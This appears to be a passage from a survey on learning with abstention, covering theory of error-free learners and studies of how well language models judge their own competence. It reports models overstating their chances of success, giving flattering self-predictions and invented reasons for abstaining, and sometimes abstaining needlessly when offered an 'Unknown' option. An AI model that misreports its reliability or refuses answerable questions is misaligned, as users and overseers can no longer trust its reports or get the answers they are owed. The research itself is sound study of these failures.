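Now suppose a part holds only if both load and temperature are at or below unknown limits, so the safe region on a graph of load against temperature is a rectangle. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 1995 theorem by Jyrki Kivinen that no finite number of examples is enough for error-free learning of rectangles in two or more dimensions.

An unlucky source of tests can force the learner to abstain on every new case, even after a million tests. Suppose the true limits are 20 kg and 20 °C, and in every test the load in kilograms and the temperature in degrees add up to 100. Every part breaks, because each test exceeds at least one limit. The next case is 30 kg at 70 °C. The part would survive if the limits were exactly 30 kg and 70 °C, and those limits fit all the earlier tests, since each had either a heavier load or a higher temperature. The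 learner cannot rule these limits out, so it has to abstain. The same reasoning applies to every new case from this source.

A learner that always answers can do well on the same problem. It answers "holds" if the load and temperature are each no higher than the highest that any tested part has survived, and otherwise answers that the part won't hold. It is wrong only when a new part would hold at a higher load or temperature than any tested part that held. By the same counting argument, that happens in at most 2% of cases after 99 tests, whatever the source.

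El-Yaniv and Wiener give a similar example with straight boundaries in the plane, where the inputs lie on two facing arcs and an error-free learner has to abstain on almost every input. But they also show that if the inputs follow any finite mixture of bell curves, the abstention rate shrinks towards zero as the examples accumulate. The method is also practical for straight boundaries. The learner adds the new input to its examples, labelled first "yes" and then "no", and checks each time whether a straight boundary can still separate the two labels. It abstains if both labels are possible.

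### Knowing what it knows

The guarantee for the metal parts assumes that the loads are drawn independently from one source. This assumption fails for an agent that chooses its own actions, because those actions affect what it sees next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption. In its model, cases arrive in any order, even one that an opponent chooses. The learner must answer accurately or abstain, and after abstaining it sees the right answer. It succeeds if the number of abstentions stays below a fixed limit.

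They illustrate the point with an agent that repeatedly crosses a network by one of three routes. The cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13. Setting all the weights to 1 fits everything it has seen and gives an estimate of 14 for each of the other routes. An agent that trusts this estimate takes the middle route forever, although the top route costs only 12.

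A more careful agent works out which costs follow from its observations. It has seen that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, so a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. From this it can work out that the bottom route costs 14. The top route includes stretches with features (0, 0, 1), whose cost it cannot yet work out. The agent therefore abstains from predicting the top route's cost, tries the route and finds the cheapest way across. Abstaining is useful here because it directs the agent to where it can learn something.

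If the class contains finitely many rules, answering only where all consistent rules agree still works. After each abstention, the learner sees the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so with 1,000 rules there are at most 999 abstentions. An opponent can force all 999 in the metal parts example. Suppose the limit is a whole number from 1 to 1,000 kg. The opponent presents loads of 2 kg, 3 kg, 4 kg and so on, and the part holds every time. Each test eliminates only one possible limit, so the learner has to abstain on every load up to 1,000 kg.

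*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) shows that allowing one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions. The learner counts how many of the remaining possible limits support each answer. If fewer than 32 (roughly the square root of 1,000) support the less popular answer, the learner gives the popular one. Otherwise it abstains. Each such abstention eliminates at least 32 limits, so the learner abstains at most 31 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves at most 31 possible limits, and the learner can then finish without further errors after at most 30 more abstentions. The total is at most 61 abstentions, and a refined version needs only about 45.

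The difference is greatest when there is one exception among many ordinary cases. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 codes opens a lock, and the learner must predict for each code whether it does. A learner that predicts "no" until the right code appears makes only one mistake, whereas a learner that is not allowed any mistakes might have to abstain on 9,999 codes.

### How much abstaining gains at each threshold

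Most users would accept some errors in return for fewer abstentions, and the threshold *t* sets the exchange rate. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses K = 1/(1 − *t*) points. In the example with one load limit, a learner that guesses "holds" in the gap is wrong only if the new load is the lightest of the 100 that would break a part, so its error rate is at most 1%. This gives the following upper limits on the average loss after 99 tests:

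| Threshold *t* | Points lost per error (K) | Loss per 100 questions if the learner guesses in the gap | Loss per 100 questions if it abstains in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Jiang proves that the break-even point at *t* = 0.5 holds for every class of yes-or-no rules. Replacing an abstention with a coin flip loses the learner K/2 points on average instead of 1. When *t* is at most 0.5, K/2 is at most 1, so coin flips do at least as well, and abstaining cannot reduce the lowest worst-case loss that a learner can guarantee.

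Above 0.5, abstaining can reduce that loss by a factor of at most K/2, which is 2 at *t* = 0.75 and 5 at *t* = 0.9. How much of this a learner obtains depends on the class:

| What the learner has to find out | Reduction in the guaranteed loss as K grows |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary yes-or-no facts | Exactly K/2 |
| A limit on one quantity | In proportion to K |
| Which one of many yes-or-no features determines the answer | In proportion to the logarithm of K, given enough features and examples |
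| A rectangle, or a straight boundary in two or more dimensions | No more than a fixed factor, given enough examples |

These differences come from what the learner still doesn't know when it has to decide. If it has never seen an arbitrary fact, both answers are equally likely in the worst case, so guessing loses K/2 points on average and abstaining loses 1. With the lock, "no" is nearly always right for an untried code. In the worst case for such problems, the exception is just likely enough that answering "no" and abstaining lose about the same, so being able to abstain helps little.

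Without abstention, the guaranteed loss depends on the VC dimension, which measures how freely the class can split inputs into two groups. If errors are forbidden, it depends on the star number. To find the star number, take one rule in the class and a set of inputs such that, for each input, another rule in the class disagrees with the first on that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. A limit on one quantity has a star number of 2, which gives the abstention rate of 2 in 100. For rectangles the star number is infinite, since any case in the unlucky series of tests could be the sole exception. Between these extremes, the two numbers don't determine the guaranteed loss, because Jiang constructs classes that have the same VC dimension and star number but whose guaranteed losses differ by a large factor.

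For arbitrary facts at thresholds of 0.5 and above, the lowest guaranteed loss equals the probability that the next question concerns a fact missing from the training data. The lower bounds on hallucination in the previous section depend on the same probability. But Jiang's results cover only questions with two possible answers. With 365 possible birthdays, a blind guess has a 1/365 chance of being right, so abstaining is better whenever *t* is above 1/365, which corresponds to a penalty of 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer.

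### If the true rule is not in the class

All these guarantees assume that the true rule belongs to the class and that the examples contain no mistakes. Suppose the metal part also breaks at around 205 kg because of a vibration that nobody anticipated. A learner that has seen parts hold at 150 kg and 412 kg will wrongly answer "holds" for 205 kg instead of abstaining, because every rule it still considers possible gives that answer. An example that contradicts every rule in the class would expose the problem, but the learner may give many wrong answers before it sees one.

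A larger class makes the assumption safer but forces the learner to abstain more. In the extreme case, the class contains every possible rule and so must include the true one. But then, whatever answer the learner gives to a new case, some rule that fits the examples it has seen gives a different answer. To avoid errors, it can only repeat answers it has seen. For X-rays or general knowledge, nobody knows a class that is both large enough to contain the true rule and small enough to let the learner answer often.

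In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) drop the assumption that some rule in the class makes no errors, and settle for matching the best rule available. They show that, under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can do as well as that rule on the cases it answers, and that it abstains less often as it sees more examples. The learner will still make many errors if the best rule does.

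### Telling a language model the penalty

Language models have no guarantee of this kind, but they can still respond to a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues) proposed stating the penalty for errors in the question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four leading models of early 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

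They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results when the question did not mention a penalty. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Score, without and with the check |
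|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 |

The check removed at least a third of the errors, and sometimes two-thirds or more, but it also lowered every model's share of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

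The models could adapt when the scoring was included in the question. Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When the stated penalty was zero, Kalai and colleagues had the models choose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, and all four became slightly more accurate. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, abstained on 63% of questions when the scoring was not mentioned, and was less accurate than the older o4-mini, which answered nearly everything. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and was more accurate than o4-mini.

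The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although it should have answered only when more than 75% sure.

The models did have some information about which answers were wrong, but they did not fully use it when deciding whether to answer. The check used only the models' own answers and judgements, and it raised the scores at every stated penalty. A system can rank its answers well and still lose points by setting its cutoff too low, as System C did.

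In ordinary use, people rarely state a penalty for errors, so a model also has to judge how much an error would matter. For example, a made-up meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

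## How well do current models judge their own competence?

A penalty for wrong answers can improve a model's choices only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Researchers have tested such estimates on coding tasks, exam questions and open mathematical problems. Nearly all the models were overconfident, although most were somewhat more confident about the tasks they went on to complete.

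### Forecasts on coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell and AUROC seemed to rise with general ability, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, the text many models generate before replying, so that the models could not work on a task before making a forecast. The models might forecast better with it on.

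Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure by offering them nine coding contracts in a row, 512 times per model. On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, although the models had failed about half of the tasks they tried. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and kept making about zero profit. GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, including Sonnet 3.5, earned much more by accepting fewer contracts. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor results came mainly from the estimates.

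In the third experiment, ten models repaired real software in 499 tasks from a benchmark called SWE-Bench Verified. They could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a test, and gave a new forecast after each one. For six of the ten models, discrimination at the end was not significantly better than after the first call, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about a task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, which improved their AUROC. It then rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and AUROC dropped below its starting value. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

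The same thing happens in physical tasks. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, calibration error was higher late in a task than early on for seven of the eight models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found stated confidence too high but useful for ranking, suggests that once an agent has committed to an action, it tends to justify it instead of criticising it. That would explain the pattern, but the experiments did not test this interpretation.

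### Many attempts at the same task

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands, for example to configure a server. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading model with openly available weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. For each task, each model forecast its chance of success from the description alone and then made 32 attempts.

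| Model | Success on TBLite (100 tasks) | Overestimate | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Adding the overestimates to the success rates gives average forecasts on TBLite of about 86%, 77% and 80%. The weakest model therefore forecast a success rate similar to the others', although it succeeded far less often.

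Researchers need repeated attempts to check a model's forecast for a single task. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts. Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, succeeded in none, so its true chance was very probably below 10%.

Models also have trouble judging whether a finished attempt succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at a TBLite task and had it pick the one most likely to have worked. Random choice would pick a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would do so 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B did so 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 65%. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was far more accurate than its judgement of the finished work. It forecast an 18% chance of success, succeeded once in 32 attempts, and then judged 31 of the 32 successful.

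When agents predicted their own scores in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), more information about the task reduced their overestimates, while more reasoning had virtually no effect.

### Forecasts on open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis (the study of curved shapes using calculus) that it had, by its own estimate, at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each conjecture, then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search, calculations and several copies running in parallel.

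Khaitan and colleagues removed eight conjectures that had already been solved and five with faulty statements. The model had "solved" two of the faulty ones, but only because the written versions left out a condition. It settled nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, compared with an average forecast of 61.7%. The proof checker Lean verified all nine, although some of the certificates assume certain geometric facts.

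| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance. But its ranking of the problems was useful, since it solved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance and only 5 of the other 70. Its AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes the true figure could easily be 0.2 higher or lower. Some of the solved problems also shared a line of proof, which weakens the evidence further.

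The model chose problems it was confident about, but this selection does not explain its overconfidence. A calibrated forecaster that picks problems by its own forecasts should still succeed on about 60% of those it gives a 60% chance. The selection does prevent the study from showing whether the model recognises hopeless problems. The model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly complete proof. For example, the one conjecture it gave a 90% chance of proving came down to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

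### Confidence on exam questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Models state their confidence in each answer, and the organisers compute a calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and taking the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the first models tested scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80%. In August 2025 the most accurate model on Scale AI's list scored 25%, with a calibration error of 50%. By February 2026, according to the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 46%, but its calibration error was also 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro had calibration errors of 46% and 49%.

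These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in general, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered wrongly. Suppose a calibrated model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of those 200 questions, it would show 80% confidence and get none right. Later models weren't used to choose the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the earlier ones. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because some confident right answers are marked wrong. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, mentioned in the wiki article, suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

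*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on a wide range of tests, some of which used questions from this exam. The best model slightly outscored the people overall, but most models scored well below them in the categories that include calibration and judging whether one can solve a problem. Part of the human advantage may come from the material, because a high-school student can easily tell that a doctoral-level physics question is too hard, whereas a model has read a lot of similar text.

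### Does a model know itself or models in general?

A model can have an AUROC above chance just by knowing which tasks are hard for most models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know anything about themselves in particular. They measured the behaviour of nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and another recorded its accuracy in different academic subjects. They correlated the measured rates with predictions from several sources. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the predictions are no help.

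| Source of the prediction | Average over nine evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

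Models made no better predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and the most advanced models did not do detectably better than smaller ones. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. When the models saw only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

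In the evaluation of accuracy by subject, the models largely did badly on the same subjects, so there was little specific to each model for it to know about itself. Other models' test results are therefore a better place to start than a new model's own answers when predicting where it will be weak. The terminal task on which two very different models both forecast 88% is consistent with this, since the forecast was accurate for only one of them.

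These results concern rates over many questions. A model working on a particular question might have information about its chance of success on that question that it lacks about its general habits. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a single run of the model can contain the information that determines one answer but never contains a rate over many situations.

### Training models to predict themselves

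Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions about their own behaviour, such as how likely they were to answer a question correctly and whether an edit to a question would change their answer. They scored the replies against a simple rule that always predicts the model's usual behaviour. Even advanced models made basic mistakes. In one example, a short misleading addition to a school maths problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs of GPT-5.5 and in all ten runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

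Zeng and colleagues then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for accurate self-predictions. Overall scores improved in all three model families, and some of the improvement carried over to question types not used in training. But the models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models predicted them. A trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model could. A user who only needs accurate predictions could get them from a separate model instead.

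Training can also change the behaviour the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the models' predictions partly described their behaviour before the training. Zeng and colleagues updated the correct answers during training to allow for this, but it made no significant difference. Their method made only small changes to the model, so the problem may depend on how much training changes the model.

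*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent when its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome of a task. In a text-based simulation, the agent's confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and the agent's success rate did not fall. It learned which tasks it tended to fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. If it succeeds at a task half the time, its confidence is therefore little help in deciding which results to keep.

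### When models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A typical question gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without giving the dog's weight. The models abstained almost every time on one dataset and hardly ever on another. Increasing a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

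Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, although the training had made them more accurate on answerable questions. They often mentioned uncertainty in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. Standing instructions that described when to abstain helped models with and without the extra training. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. Nobody could answer most of the questions, so they test whether a model notices a defective question more than whether it knows its own limits.

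Models can also abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions and then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it about 35% of the time, and their accuracy across all questions fell from 79% to 59%. When the researchers removed the option and asked the abstained questions again, the models got about 66% right, against 50% by chance. The models chose a third option labelled with a random word, such as "Cerulean", nearly as often as one labelled "Unknown". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself can trigger abstention, and that models may be imitating abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

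Figures from Ling and colleagues suggest that much of the uncertainty was real. When the models had to answer the questions they had abstained on, they got about 66% right, as would a model that could answer a third of them and guessed the rest. When the models could answer "Unknown", about 91% of their other answers were right, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. Abstaining was therefore better for a user who wants only answers that are more than 66% likely to be right. But the models' explanations for abstaining were clearly wrong. In at least 94.6% of cases they cited a problem with the question, although every question had a definite answer.

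### Do the theorems explain these failures?

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) links the drop in abstention after reasoning training to the consistent reasoning paradox, the theorem about systems that always answer, however a problem is worded. Ravikumar accepts that current models do not meet the theorem's conditions, but argues that the theorem and the experiments all point to the same missing ability, calibrated abstention, and that models will not fully acquire it until the main benchmarks stop giving zero credit for "I don't know".

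The theorem does not support this link. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, and the theorem applies equally to both, so it cannot explain why one abstains less than the other. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not imply any average rate. The questions also differ, since the paradox needs numbers given as programs, while the question about the dog leaves out its weight. Even for the paradox's own questions, one can build an error-free system that abstains when time runs out without changing any benchmark.

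Ravikumar also offers a more ordinary explanation, that models learn to answer because training rewards right answers and gives nothing for abstaining. This explanation fits the evidence better. Kirichenko and colleagues examined models saved at successive stages of training and found that abstention fell in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Developers can test the explanation directly by changing the rewards. According to Ravikumar, an error rate below 10% on a suitable abstention test after better training alone would count against the claim about benchmarks, though it would not affect the theorem.

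The case for changing benchmarks does not depend on the theorem either. When Ravikumar rescored published results for eight models from 2024 on short factual questions, GPT-4o ranked second by accuracy but sixth at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to overconfidence. On the same terminal tasks, one model overestimated its success by 13 points and another by 38. In other experiments, training or a fuller task description reduced such errors. A theorem that no training can evade cannot explain the part of an error that training removes. A theorem might explain some of the remaining error, but an average error rate is not enough to show that.

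Measurements can test Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts fairly directly, because it predicts a minimum error rate for models that imitate their training text. To test whether the bound explains a particular base model's mistakes, researchers could compare the model's error rate with the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. The diagonal theorems predict no such rate, and even a model with perfect discrimination on every benchmark would not contradict them, because benchmarks do not normally contain questions built from the model's own code.
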